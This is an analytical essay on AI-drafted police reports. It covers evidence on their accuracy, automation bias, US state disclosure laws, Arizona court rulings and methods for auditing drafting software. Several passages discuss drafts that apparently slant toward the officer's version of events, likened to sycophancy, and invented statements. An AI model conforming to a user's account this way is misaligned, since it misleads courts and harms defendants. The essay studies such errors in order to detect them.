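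The result is also statistically fragile, because the reviewers rated several qualities and any of them might have differed by chance. A common correction for six comparisons divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by six, which gives 0.008. The figure of 0.038 doesn't meet that threshold, unless it already includes such a correction. Adams and colleagues also report that all six estimates were unfavorable to AI. If each were equally likely to be favorable or unfavorable, all six would fall on the same side, for or against AI, only about 3 percent of the time. But that calculation assumes the six are independent, and a reviewer who dislikes a report will tend to rate it lower on every quality.

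The equal approval rates are evidence against the ACLU's conclusion that experienced police managers, at least, are not fooled by the quality of AI writing. Supervisors may have sensed that something was wrong with these reports, but they did not treat them differently.

Axon describes its own blind study in *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives*. Reviewers scored each narrative from 1 to 5 on five qualities, which did not include accuracy.

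| | Adams and colleagues | Axon |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 92 sergeants and more senior officers | 24 experts in policing, criminal law, and equity and inclusion |
| Reports | 80, of which 20 involved Draft One | 118, of which 59 involved Draft One |
| Source of the reports | A randomised trial | Customers who share data with Axon |
| Accuracy | Lower with AI (p = 0.038) | Not rated |
| Main other results | No overall difference; equal approval rates | Higher for terminology (p = 0.033) and coherence (p = 0.019); similar for completeness, neutrality and objectivity |

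The documentation gives several sample sizes. An earlier version listed 60 narratives in each group. The current one lists 59, because Axon removed one incomplete narrative and one that mentioned Draft One by name. Two reviewers rated each narrative, which should give 118 ratings per group for each quality, but the table of average scores shows 113. A separate comparison of how strongly the narratives describe suspects' actions lists 66 officer-only items and 49 from Draft One. The 66 items can't be narratives, since the officer-only group had only 59.

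These discrepancies may be harmless, but Axon doesn't explain them all. Its favourable results are also no more reliable than the unfavourable one from Adams and colleagues. Correcting for five comparisons would lower the significance threshold to 0.01, and neither of Axon's two significant results would meet it. The officers in Axon's study had also used Draft One in their ordinary work. If they tended to choose it for simpler incidents, or if better writers were keener to try it, the groups would have differed even without the software.

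Even if the gains in terminology and coherence are real, they offer little reassurance about errors. A draft that merges two conflicting accounts into one may well score higher for coherence because it leaves out the conflict. Supervisors in Manchester also thought the software had noticeably improved their officers' reports, according to Boehme and colleagues. If clear prose makes the police work seem good, supervisors may look less hard for mistakes.

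### Automation bias and what people edit

Research on automation bias began with aviation, but a medical experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

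Inexperienced radiologists got about 80 percent of their ratings right when the machine's suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists, who did best when it was wrong, fell from 82 to 46 percent. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and a real product might be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. But rarer errors are not necessarily easier to catch, because a long run of good drafts gives an officer less reason to read the next one closely.

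Doctors who edit text offer a closer comparison with police drafting. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area answered 18 simulated patient messages, starting from AI-written drafts. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission, according to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). The doctors sent between 35 and 45 percent of the faulty drafts unchanged, and 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately. All but one doctor sent at least one reply that contained an error, Medical Economics reports. Yet 75 percent of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

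Seven to nine of the doctors (35 to 45 percent) sent a faulty draft untouched. Since 13 to 15 left the error in, at least four must have edited the draft and still missed it. This is a problem for rules that measure how much an officer has changed, such as Draft One's optional minimum-editing setting. The placeholders have a similar limit, because they make the officer work on the gaps the software has marked and not on the sentences around them.

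The doctors knew that the patients weren't real, so they may have been less careful than usual. They also had no memory of the events to compare with the draft, whereas an officer was at the scene. Having been there should help the officer notice an action that the draft invented. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports a test of a Korean-developed system in which one of 50 drafts recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. All but the least experienced of the six doctors who edited that draft removed them. One invented procedure is very little evidence, but it shows that people can catch a concrete false statement when they have something to check it against.

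People don't always rely on AI-written text. Clinicians at NYU Langone Health used AI-written drafts of replies to patients only about 20 percent of the time when they were available, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real consultations, researchers found no sign that specialists had copied AI-generated assessments into their notes. The notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help were statistically almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't.

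Those specialists still saw the patients themselves, so they had formed their own views by the time they recorded the visit. Editing a finished draft is a different task. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, people who had already written down their own opinions still left the chatbot's version unchanged more than three quarters of the time. People who have formed a view therefore don't always defend it against a well-written alternative, though a doctor with a patient to treat has a better reason to do so than someone answering a survey.

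### Tired officers also write poor reports

Supporters can fairly object that all this compares the software with an ideal officer. A real officer may be writing the fourth report of the night from memory, after the shift should have ended. In the studies of handwritten witness statements, nearly all the statements had omissions and additions. The emergency department study found six omissions in the AI drafts and compared them with what doctors had written by hand about the same patients. In 21 of 36 cases, the doctors had left out the same item.

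In another hospital study, *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, reviewers compared one-line summaries by a model and by doctors without knowing who wrote which, and rated the model's higher for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. The researchers note that the model's performance did not decline with the number of notes in a patient's file, whereas a large file tires a doctor. This is good evidence that software can summarise a written file better than a busy professional. A police report is partly such a summary, but it also has to include what the officer saw, which is not in any file until the officer supplies it.

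The best evidence for combining software with human review comes from Kyoto University Hospital. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) asked 17 doctors to write discharge summaries and referral letters for six simulated patients. Eight edited AI drafts, and nine wrote from scratch using the same templates. Eye specialists who did not know how each document had been produced generally rated the edited drafts above those written from scratch, and rated the unedited drafts lowest.

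The drafts did not clearly save time. Doctors who had them finished summaries about a minute faster but took nearly a minute longer over referrals, and either difference could have been due to chance. The trial was also small, and the hospital's eye department had helped develop the software. More importantly for police work, the doctors had everything they needed to check a draft in a written record that they could search and copy from. An officer has a recording that takes as long to play as the event lasted, and must rely on memory for anything it missed.

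Supporters also say that drafts include speech the officer did not notice or doesn't remember, as the Justice Department's COPS Office reports. A detective in Oklahoma City told the office that the technology keeps officers more accountable and had improved the detective's own writing. A fuller account is an advantage, especially if it includes a suspect's explanation that the officer would have left out. But the officer can't confirm from memory a remark he or she never noticed, so for these details the signature adds no assurance beyond the transcript unless the officer listens to the recording.

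In Hertfordshire, some officers said that ADA let them look at the witness and think about their next question instead of typing. One officer with dyslexia reported "huge" time savings and found it easier to build a rapport. Another, who normally took three or four pages of notes, took less than one page. That may well have made for a better interview, but it also left the officer with fewer notes to check the draft against.

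The software could still help officers who struggle with writing. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird expect it to improve the worst statements but weaken the best, because skilled officers will settle for something closer to the average. Several of the Hertfordshire officers thought that only experienced colleagues should use it, because they know what evidence an offence requires and what a draft has left out. The experienced officers also reported saving the least time, because they spent longer correcting the drafts.

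An officer who is too tired to write a careful report at the end of a shift is probably also too tired to notice that "toward his waistband" has become "into his waistband" in a model's draft. Fatigue tends to leave gaps, clumsy sentences and spelling mistakes in a report the officer writes alone, and a supervisor can see these and send the report back. If the officer approves a draft instead, the same fatigue may result in a complete, well-written report with a mistake that nobody has noticed.

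## Disclosure: what courts and defendants are told

A judge or defence lawyer may catch a mistake in a report that both the officer and the supervisor missed, and they have more reason to look for one if they know that software wrote the first draft. Police can label the report to show that software was involved, have the officer certify that its contents are correct, or give the defence the first draft. Of these, only the first draft lets a lawyer see what the officer changed.

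### California's SB 524

California's SB 524 requires the label and the certificate, and it makes police departments keep the first draft, but it doesn't require them to give that draft to the defence. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 October 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026 as section 13663 of the Penal Code. According to an analysis for the Legislature, the aim was to tell people who rely on a police report if AI had written some or all of it.

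The law requires each department to have a policy under which officers must name every AI program they used and include this sentence: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The Legislature's analysis and Police1, a news site for police officers, both describe a label on every page. But the enacted text also allows the label to appear within the body of the report, so one mention may be enough. The required sentence is the same whether software tidied up an officer's dictation or wrote the whole narrative from a transcript.

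The officer must also sign to verify that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are "true and correct". Under Axon's default statement, the officer instead vouches that the report accurately represents their recollection. If an officer includes a background remark that the recording picked up but they never heard, they can truthfully sign the Californian statement, because somebody did make the remark, but not Axon's. The reverse is true if the officer misremembers the colour of a car and the report repeats the mistake. Neither statement helps if the officer has come to remember a false detail from the draft.

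The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the signed report. The law defines the first draft as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence", which seems to cover only one draft. If an officer generates a draft, adds that the man reached for his waistband and then generates a second, the department may need to keep only the first. A lawyer comparing that draft with the signed report would see that someone had added the detail about the waistband, but not whether the model or the officer had chosen the words.

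SB 524 requires a log of who used the AI and which video and audio went into the report. The log need not show the officer's edits or what the officer typed in beforehand. The law firm LCW's summary, *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI Assisted Police Reports*, says departments must keep every draft and log who made changes, but neither duty is in the enacted text. The firm may have worked from an earlier version, since legislators amended the bill several times. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524 (Arreguín)* (2025) was still proposing changes to a June version.

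Companies that supply the software may use a department's information only for that department's purposes or under a court order. But the law makes a broad exception that lets them access the data to fix faults, reduce bias, improve accuracy or refine the system.

It is less clear whether the law covers an officer who types notes into ChatGPT. The law's general definition of AI is broad enough to include this, but the next sentence applies the term to software that drafts from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. A court could read that sentence as giving examples or as limiting the definition.

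EFF supported SB 524 and welcomed its requirement that departments keep first drafts, because judges, defence lawyers and auditors could then see which parts of a report the officer had written. They would need the draft to do this, but the bill gives them no new right to it. It also sets no penalty for a department that keeps no draft, and does not specify what a court should do with an unlabelled report.

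### Utah's earlier law and the bills of 2026

California was the second state, after Utah, to require police to disclose that AI had drafted a report, as Ferguson wrote in an article carried by the Kiowa County Press. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or SB 180, took effect on 7 May 2025, almost eight months before California's law. Police1 mistakenly called California the first.

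Utah's law is much shorter. A report that AI wrote wholly or partly must contain a disclaimer, and its author must certify that they "read and reviewed" it for accuracy. An officer who checked carefully but missed an error can therefore sign truthfully. The law doesn't require departments to keep drafts or logs. The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reported that the sponsor, Senator Stephanie Pitcher, a former prosecutor, told a committee she had not known of any Utah department using the technology when she began thinking about the bill.

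Pitcher tried to go further in 2026. SB 205, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), would have made departments publish which safeguards their software offered and whether officers had to use them. The bill's examples of safeguards closely match Draft One's optional settings, including minimum editing, planted errors, an acknowledgement of AI use and limits on types of crime. Anyone could then have found out which checks a department had switched off. But a breach would not have stopped prosecutors from using the report as evidence. The Senate passed the bill with no votes against it. On 6 March the House killed it by striking its enacting clause, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy (2026).

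Two bills would require more than California does. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1294* (2026) would require officers to mark the passages AI wrote, where technically feasible. According to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, a committee has postponed the bill until 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the executive law* (2026), introduced in May, would set similar rules and require a broader log. The table compares the two laws in force with these two bills.

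| | Utah law | California law | Virginia bill | New York bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label on the report | Yes | Yes, naming the program | Yes, naming the program | Yes, naming the program |
| AI passages marked | No | No | Where feasible | Where feasible |
| Officer certifies | Review for accuracy | Review, and that the facts are true | Review for accuracy | Review for accuracy |
| First draft kept | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
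| Log of later changes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Log of source material | No | Video and audio | Video and audio | All materials, including "other inputs" |
| Signed report goes to the defendant | Not covered | Not covered | After arrest or summons | After arrest or citation |

Only New York's log would clearly cover the details an officer types in before the software writes the draft. None of the four requires police to give the defence the first draft.

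Other states' laws on AI may affect police without addressing police reports. CNA's *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (July 2026) reviews legislation in four states. It describes Texas's as focused on transparency and banned uses, and Colorado's on discrimination by high-risk systems. It singles out California's for its focus on evidence in police reports.

### How a lawyer could use the first draft

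American courts generally let lawyers challenge a witness with an earlier statement that contradicts the testimony. If an officer testifies that a man reached into his waistband but earlier wrote that he reached "toward his waistband", the defence can ask about the change. In some courts the jury may also treat the earlier version as evidence of what happened.

A machine-written draft fits this rule badly. Suppose the software wrote "toward" and the officer changed it to "into". The officer never wrote "toward", and may have changed it because it was wrong. SB 524 favours the officer here, because it allows only the signed report to count as the officer's statement. This is fair to an officer who deletes a gesture that the software invented. The defence can presumably still ask why the officer made the change, since the edit was the officer's own act. It can also play the recording, in which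 the officer may well have said "toward". No appellate court appears to have decided how broadly the clause applies.

The same clause may make the draft harder to get. California prosecutors must give the defence any relevant written statements by the witnesses they plan to call. If the draft is not the officer's statement, a prosecutor can argue that this duty doesn't cover it.

The defence would then have to rely on the duty to disclose favourable evidence, which the Supreme Court established in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963). Later rulings extended it to evidence that undermines a prosecution witness, and to evidence that only the police have. A draft could qualify if the officer cut a suspect's words "I'm getting my phone" from it. But the constitutional duty covers only evidence with a reasonable probability of changing the outcome. A prosecutor who has already handed over the recording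 may well conclude that the draft adds nothing, although only the draft shows that the officer removed the remark.

A department can't disclose a draft it has deleted. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the Supreme Court held that failing to preserve evidence that might have helped a defendant violates the Constitution only if the police acted in bad faith. A defendant would struggle to show bad faith when software deletes every draft automatically, so a law that requires departments to keep drafts can give defendants evidence they would otherwise lose.

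Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. The rule against it usually prevents prosecutors from giving a jury the arresting officer's signed report in place of the officer's testimony. Under one exception, a prosecutor may read the report aloud if the officer no longer remembers the event well enough to testify, made or adopted the report while the memory was fresh, and the report accurately reflects what the officer knew. Officers who approved a sentence without remembering the detail can't truthfully say it reflects what they knew.

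More often, the officer rereads the report before the trial and then testifies from refreshed memory. The defence can usually ask to see a document that a witness used to refresh their memory, though in some courts the judge decides whether to allow it. This is normally the signed report. The draft may have influenced the officer's memory months earlier, but to get it under this rule, a lawyer would probably have to show that the officer had used it to prepare to testify.

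These rules are least useful to defendants who plead guilty, as the great majority do. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not require prosecutors to disclose, before a plea agreement, evidence that only undermines their witnesses' credibility.

### "The AI wrote that"

Prosecutors in King County, Washington, explained their refusal to accept AI-assisted narratives in a memo of 25 September 2024, which GeekWire obtained through a records request. They considered how the missing draft could affect the officer. Fair and Just Prosecution describes the office as the first in the country to announce such a refusal publicly.

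FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle Office of Police Accountability recommends SPD develop policy around AI use* reproduces the memo in full. In the memo, chief deputy prosecutor Daniel Clark objected that most AI products did not meet the security rules for criminal justice information. Axon's Draft One did, but it kept neither its original draft nor a record of the officer's corrections, and Axon did not track how often the product made mistakes. Clark expected officers to miss small errors, like the one in a draft that wrongly placed another officer at a scene.

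Clark then described what could happen in court. An officer testifies that the report is accurate, and the defence proves that it isn't. The officer blames the software, but no draft exists to confirm this. Prosecutors may then have to tell the defence in every later case that the officer once certified a false report, which can end a career. Clark worried that officers could not show that they had overlooked a mistake rather than lied.

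Keeping the draft would answer that objection by showing whether the software wrote the false sentence. An officer couldn't blame the software for a sentence that isn't in the draft. Even if the sentence is there, the officer has admitted to signing it, and a competent defence lawyer will ask which other sentences the officer approved without checking. A California officer would also have verified in writing that the facts were true.

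The King County prosecutors' policy covers only criminal cases. In August 2024 someone complained that a Seattle police sergeant was using ChatGPT, Grammarly and other tools to help write internal reports, according to Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025). The sergeant acknowledged using AI but denied entering sensitive information. Seattle's police watchdog found that the prosecutors' policy did not apply because the matter was not a criminal case. FOX 13 Seattle describes the internal reports as associated with the use of force, and officers have a particularly strong interest in how such incidents are recorded.

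Clark wrote that the office hoped to rely on such reports in the near future. It was still refusing them in April 2025 and does not appear to have announced a change since. Other prosecutors have been less strict. In September 2026, the prosecutor for Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, only urged police to be cautious, Jones reported.

### Drafts as unused material in England and Wales

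In England and Wales, a general disclosure law, the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, may already cover machine-written drafts. Under the Act and its code of practice, police must keep material that may be relevant to a case and list what the prosecution does not plan to use, known as unused material. Prosecutors must disclose any unused material that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining their case or helping the accused.

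The code specifically requires police to keep draft witness statements whose content differs from the final version. This rule seems to cover the drafts that Hertfordshire's ADA software produced, at least when the officer or witness corrected more than spelling. Officers are often witnesses too, so it could also cover a draft of an officer's own statement. But the code predates language models, and someone could argue that text is not a draft of a witness's statement until the witness has approved it.

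Unlike any of the American laws and bills, the English system gives the defence a list on which the draft should appear. A lawyer who sees it there can ask for it. But the police write the descriptions on the list, and "draft statement" is much less informative than "AI draft describing a woman whom the witness had not described". The defence gets the draft itself only if the draft meets the test for disclosure. In the magistrates' courts, which deal with most criminal cases, the main statutory duty to disclose begins only after a plea of not guilty. Prosecutors have some earlier duties under common law, but a defendant who pleads guilty at once may never see the list.

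### Two rulings in Arizona

In autumn 2026, a court in Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, had to decide how to treat labels on two arrest reports. On 29 October, a state trooper arrested a driver on suspicion of drunk driving. According to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026), the trooper reported a speed of 100 miles per hour, the smell of alcohol, open containers in the car and all six signs of intoxication in sobriety tests. The report ended with a note that Truleo, another AI drafting product, had assisted. The note also attributed every fact to the officer's own account (Henderson, *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*, 2026).

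Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner hearing the case in place of a judge, said he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the factual allegations, so he could not determine probable cause. He released the driver but left prosecutors free to continue the case. The driver missed his next court date.

The ruling was harsh on the trooper, since people can adopt facts that someone else has put into words. Raul Garcia, who represents the trooper's department, told ABC News that troopers must check each draft against body camera footage and that a supervisor must review the report. But neither check appeared on the label. Fenzel was also reasonably worried about the facts themselves. The smell of alcohol and failed sobriety tests appear in many drunk-driving reports, so a language model could easily add them to one where they don't belong, and nothing in the label showed whether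 that had happened.

Fenzel's second ruling was more moderate. Police in the suburb of Gilbert arrested a woman on 12 November after a domestic disturbance, and the officer disclosed that Draft One had generated the report. The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026) reports that Fenzel found no probable cause for the most serious charge, aggravated assault, because the narrative mentioned no specific threat and no movement towards the alleged victim. He found probable cause for two lesser charges, but gave the evidence limited weight because the officer had not explained how much the AI had contributed.

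The county's prosecutors have tried to supply better wording. Grigg (2026), in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, reported on an email they had sent to police agencies, dated 10 November. That was two days before the Gilbert arrest, so the email can only have been a response to the first ruling. According to The Phoenix Focal, the prosecutors admitted that they did not know exactly what judges wanted. In their template, the officer declares that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid", for tasks such as grammar and organisation, and that all the facts came from the officer's own investigation.

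This statement could be true if an officer wrote the report and had software correct it, but it would be false for an ordinary Draft One report, where the software writes the narrative from a transcript that includes other people's words. The template also has the officer declare that AI did not independently establish any facts. An officer can't know this without checking each sentence against the recording and his or her own memory. Officers who paste the template into every report may add a false statement about the software to any errors it made.

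### Whether a label changes how people read

Senator Jesse Arreguín's office justified SB 524 by saying that AI hallucinations could deprive people of their liberty. A disclosure label doesn't identify hallucinations, so it can help only if it makes readers more sceptical or leads them to look for errors.

In experiments by Spearing, Gile and colleagues, neither a disclaimer nor a warning significantly reduced the influence of misleading AI text, but correcting the specific misinformation did. These results give little reason to expect a general label to make readers resist a false detail. By analogy, a defence lawyer who shows the judge that a sentence contradicts the recording should do more to counter that sentence than a notice on the report would.

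The readers in those experiments were members of the public and had no decision to make about what they read. Fenzel could refuse to rely on the report, and in the drunk-driving case he did. A judge may therefore act on a label without getting better at spotting which statements are false. Refusing to rely on a report protects a defendant if its statements are false, but it may also free a dangerous driver whose arrest the trooper described correctly.

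The label may be more useful to a defence lawyer as a reason to ask for the draft, the recording and the log. It can serve that purpose even if it doesn't change anyone's impression of the prose. But the lawyer needs time to follow it up, and many public defenders don't have enough in a minor case.

Critics object that people will soon stop reading a label that appears on every page. No study appears to have tested this with police reports, but the concern is reasonable. If a department drafts 95% of its reports with software, a judge who sees California's disclosure on one of them learns almost nothing about how it differs from the others. Printing the disclosure once in the body of the report, as the law allows, reduces the repetition but makes the disclosure easier to miss.

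Labels can also discourage honesty if they have consequences. After Fenzel's first ruling, an Arizona officer risks losing an arrest by disclosing the use of AI. Hiding it would be hard to detect, because the experienced supervisors Adams and colleagues tested could not tell which reports were AI-assisted.

Readers would have more reason to look at labels that marked the passages AI wrote, as the Virginia and New York bills propose, because the labels would vary from one report to the next and show a judge where to start. They would also come closer to answering Fenzel's question about how much the AI had contributed. But they wouldn't show where the software got its information. A judge could see that software wrote "he reached into his waistband" and still not know whether that detail came from the officer's narration, a colleague's question or a guess by the model.

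## Audit: how conformity could be detected and measured

In an Australian test on a past case, Draft One wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. According to the officer who reviewed the draft, the woman had said on the body camera footage that there were no threats. *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) takes this example from Australia's ABC News. Comparing the draft with the recording revealed the error, which a label disclosing the use of AI would not have done. One comparison can't show how often drafts contain errors or whether those errors tend to follow the police version of events.

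An audit can examine one report, a department's use of the software, or the software itself.

| Object of the audit | Question | Data it requires |
|---|---|---|
| One report | Where did each statement come from, and is it right? | The recording, the transcript, anything the officer typed or dictated, the first draft and the signed report |
| A department's use | How often do errors reach signed reports? | A list of all AI-drafted reports, a random sample of them with their recordings, the usage logs and the software settings |
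| The software | Does the draft change with the officer's version of events? | Access to the product, test recordings and permission to publish the results |

These audits can reach different conclusions because careful officers may produce good reports with poor software, and officers can add false details to a draft after good software has written it. Results also depend on the software's settings, and departments have been switching off safeguards, according to Marketplace's *Police depts. are quietly disabling AI report safeguards* (2025), an interview with a journalist who investigated this for Mother Jones. A good result from a department that plants errors in its drafts as a safeguard is therefore weak evidence about a department that doesn't.

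### What EFF found in 2025

In spring 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) sent public records requests to dozens of police agencies it believed were using Draft One. It asked for reports, usage logs, settings, contracts, training materials, evaluations and emails with Axon. Some agencies cooperated, while others quoted high fees or claimed their settings were exempt from disclosure. California exempts police narratives altogether.

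An agency could usually find its AI-drafted reports only if it had labelled them. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida required a disclosure at the end of each one, so its records manager searched for "Draft One" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. EFF cut its request to ten reports because of the cost. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, required no disclosure and replied that they couldn't produce a list. Labels let an auditor draw a random sample, even if they may do little for someone reading a single report. The Palm Beach reports would still have been a poor sample for studying arrests, because the office allowed Draft One only for incidents without a criminal charge.

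EFF published its findings that July. Draft One logged when an officer requested a draft or signed the statement of responsibility, and when someone changed the settings. It did not keep the first draft or any later version. Officers who used another company's records system copied the text into it, and the draft disappeared when they closed the window. In Axon's own records system, only the submitted report remained.

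Nobody could therefore tell which sentences the software wrote and which the officer wrote. EFF gives the example of a report in which a suspect makes a threatening gesture. The officer might have added the gesture from memory, or the model might have inferred it from the audio. If the officer had generated several drafts from one recording, nobody could check whether the drafts differed.

The logs were also awkward to use because, according to EFF, an administrator could look up only one officer or one report at a time and couldn't export a list of everyone who had used the software. But when police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to answer a journalist's request, an Axon representative told them that the company internally tracked reports written with the software, and sent them the data.

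Axon had discarded the drafts deliberately. One of its product managers explained at a roundtable that the company didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. A police chief could still compare signed reports with their recordings, so EFF went too far in concluding that not even a chief had a meaningful way to audit the use of Draft One. Police in Boulder, Colorado, tried making this comparison every month, according to the Federation of American Scientists. These audits can find errors, but without the first draft they can't show whether the software or the officer made them.

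### Axon's reply and the change to retention

Axon told Ars Technica that Draft One followed the existing police practice of saving only the approved report, not the edits. It added that a permanent log recorded every use of the software, and that departments could now export the number of drafts each officer had generated and submitted. The export addressed part of EFF's complaint, but draft counts can't be used to determine whether the officer or the software wrote a given sentence.

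The comparison with ordinary reports is partly fair, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report typed in a word processor. EFF answers that a Draft One report has two sources, Axon's software and the officer, so the text that passes between them is itself a record. A lawyer also can't cross-examine a language model about a deleted sentence, as they could an officer who had written it.

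Axon's *FAQ* (June 2025) describes how the company compares drafts with submitted reports from participating customers to find out what needs improving. A language model summarises the edits and removes personal information. In Axon's example, the edit becomes "Addition of evidence and chain of custody to document weapon", and a placeholder replaces the word "black" in the description of a suspect. Such summaries may show Axon what its drafts tend to lack, but not whether an edit favoured the officer or whether the software makes more mistakes about Black suspects.

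After California required departments to keep first drafts, Axon announced a retention feature for December 2025. According to Axon's May 2026 guide, the feature is off by default. Once a department turns it on, the system saves the draft before the officer edits it. An auditor can compare this draft with the signed report and see whether the officer changed "toward" to "into" or deleted a suspect's explanation.

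The system still doesn't save edited versions of the draft or the details the officer typed or dictated. The log shows only that the officer added some details, so an auditor who finds a detail in the draft but not in the recording can't trace its source. The guide also doesn't make clear what happens to a draft that the officer rejects, or replaces after adding more details.

Departments can also lose drafts they meant to keep. A department can set the system to delete each draft along with its recording, but Axon warns against this if the department must keep reports longer than footage, as one in California may have to. If a court seals part of a case and the department redacts the narrative in Axon's records system, the system deletes the whole original draft unless someone has downloaded it.

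Axon offers the feature only in the United States, so a British force couldn't use it to keep the drafts from before and after human edits, which Calder and colleagues list as intermediate, unused material.

Axon's plan to learn each department's preferences would create another gap. Axon says the original drafts and reports would remain untouched, but the system would delete its working copies within six hours and keep only rules without case or evidence numbers. An auditor could read a rule that replaces "grabbed" with "guided", but couldn't trace it to the original reports to check whether "guided" was accurate.

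### A paired test

A paired test holds the recording fixed and changes only the officer's stated version of events, much as the sycophancy experiments changed only the user's position. It doesn't need any department's past drafts, and an auditor could run it on Draft One through the box for additional details:

1. Choose a set of recordings and, before generating any drafts, list the disputed facts in each, such as whether a man pulled his arm away.
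2. For each recording, write two sets of officer's notes that match in length and tone but take opposite positions on those facts.
3. Generate a draft from each set, with the same incident type, draft length and settings.
4. Have people who don't know which notes produced which draft record what each one states as plain fact.
5. Count the facts on which the two drafts differ, and note whether each difference follows the officer's notes.

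The score is

Net conformity = (T − A) / N

where N is the number of disputed facts, T is the number on which the draft changed in the same direction as the officer's notes, and A is the number on which it changed in the opposite direction. Two drafts from identical notes may also differ by chance. Subtracting A corrects for this, because chance differences should go each way about equally often.

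The numbers in this table are invented. They suppose 50 recordings with four disputed facts each.

| What the recording contains about the fact | N | T | A | Net conformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 42 | 2 | 50% |
| Ambiguous evidence | 70 | 17 | 3 | 20% |
| Clear evidence | 50 | 7 | 1 | 12% |
| All facts | 200 | 66 | 6 | 30% |

The 12 percent would be the most worrying result, even though it is the lowest, because when the recording settles a point, the draft should stay the same whatever the officer typed. When the recording contains nothing about a point, the draft can include the officer's memory as long as it is identified as memory. A draft that said "I added from memory that he reached for his waistband" would not count as a change, because it doesn't state the reach as fact. Software could therefore lower its score by showing where its information came from, without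 leaving anything out.

The overall 30 percent figure would depend heavily on the mix of recordings, so a tester should publish the separate rows. The 200 facts also provide less information than 200 unrelated facts would, because facts from the same recording may change together.

An officer's version can enter a draft through remarks to the camera as well as typed notes. To test the effect of these remarks, researchers could stage an incident, record the officer's commentary separately and mix two versions of it into copies of the same audio. They could also attribute the typed detail to a bystander instead of the officer. If the software wrote "he pulled away" for the officer but "a witness stated that he pulled away" for the bystander, it would be presenting the detail as fact only when it came from the officer.

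A perfect score of zero on the paired test wouldn't prove that the software was neutral. A program that wrote "he resisted" in every draft, whatever the officer typed, would score zero. The test detects only drafts that change with what the officer types, so an auditor also needs a way to detect a slant that is the same in every draft.

### Doubts, missing statements and edits

An auditor can measure lost doubt by marking every hedged statement in a recording and looking for it in the draft, as Du and colleagues did with hospital documents. In another invented example, a set of recordings contains 50 hedged statements, and the drafts include 30 of them but turn 12 of those into definite claims. The software has removed the doubt from 40 percent of the hedged statements it kept and omitted the other 20 statements entirely. The auditor should report both figures, because software that omitted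 every hedged statement would never turn one into a definite claim. It would also help to count each speaker's statements separately, because cutting "I think" from an officer's accusation hurts the suspect, while cutting it from the suspect's denial may help the suspect.

To measure omissions, people who haven't seen the drafts could list the important statements in each recording and who made them. If the drafts included 45 of 60 statements by officers (75 percent), 16 of 40 by suspects (40 percent) and 6 of 20 by bystanders (30 percent), the difference would need an explanation, which may be that officers said more that belonged in a report. The fairest comparison is with reports that officers write themselves, which may leave out even more of what suspects say. The people listing statements should work from the audio, because a transcript that credits a suspect's words to an officer would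 hide the omission.

Counting strong words is easier but less useful. In its blind study of report quality, Axon classed the words describing suspects' actions by how physical they were, with "run" as very active, "walk" as active and "sit" as passive. Reports written with Draft One scored 0.76 for very active words, against 1.9 for those officers wrote alone. Axon suggests that the less active wording may better support the presumption of innocence. Perhaps it does, but "ran" is the right word if a suspect ran, and the study didn't compare the reports with what the suspects had done.

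If a department keeps both the first draft and the signed report, the edits between them are the easiest thing to count. In Warren, Michigan, officers trying Draft One had to write as little as 10 percent of a narrative themselves, according to Fradella and White. That could mean that the drafts were good or that the officers barely checked them, and an edit count alone can't show which. Two departments could each change 5 percent of the words in 100 drafts containing a total of 20 errors, even if officers in one corrected 18 of the errors and officers in the other corrected two and spent the rest of their changes on punctuation.

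Many edits don't show that a report is accurate either, since an officer can rewrite an accurate draft to match a mistaken memory. An auditor therefore has to sort edits by what they do, separating the correction of a name the software transcribed wrongly from the deletion of "I think" or the suspect's explanation. Additions that the recording can't confirm belong in their own group, because many will be the observations that make an officer's report worth having.

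Logs can at least identify some reviews that were too short. Reading a 600-word draft at 240 words per minute takes two and a half minutes, so an officer who signs 40 seconds after the draft appears has not read it properly. A longer gap doesn't show that the officer read the draft, since they may have been doing something else.

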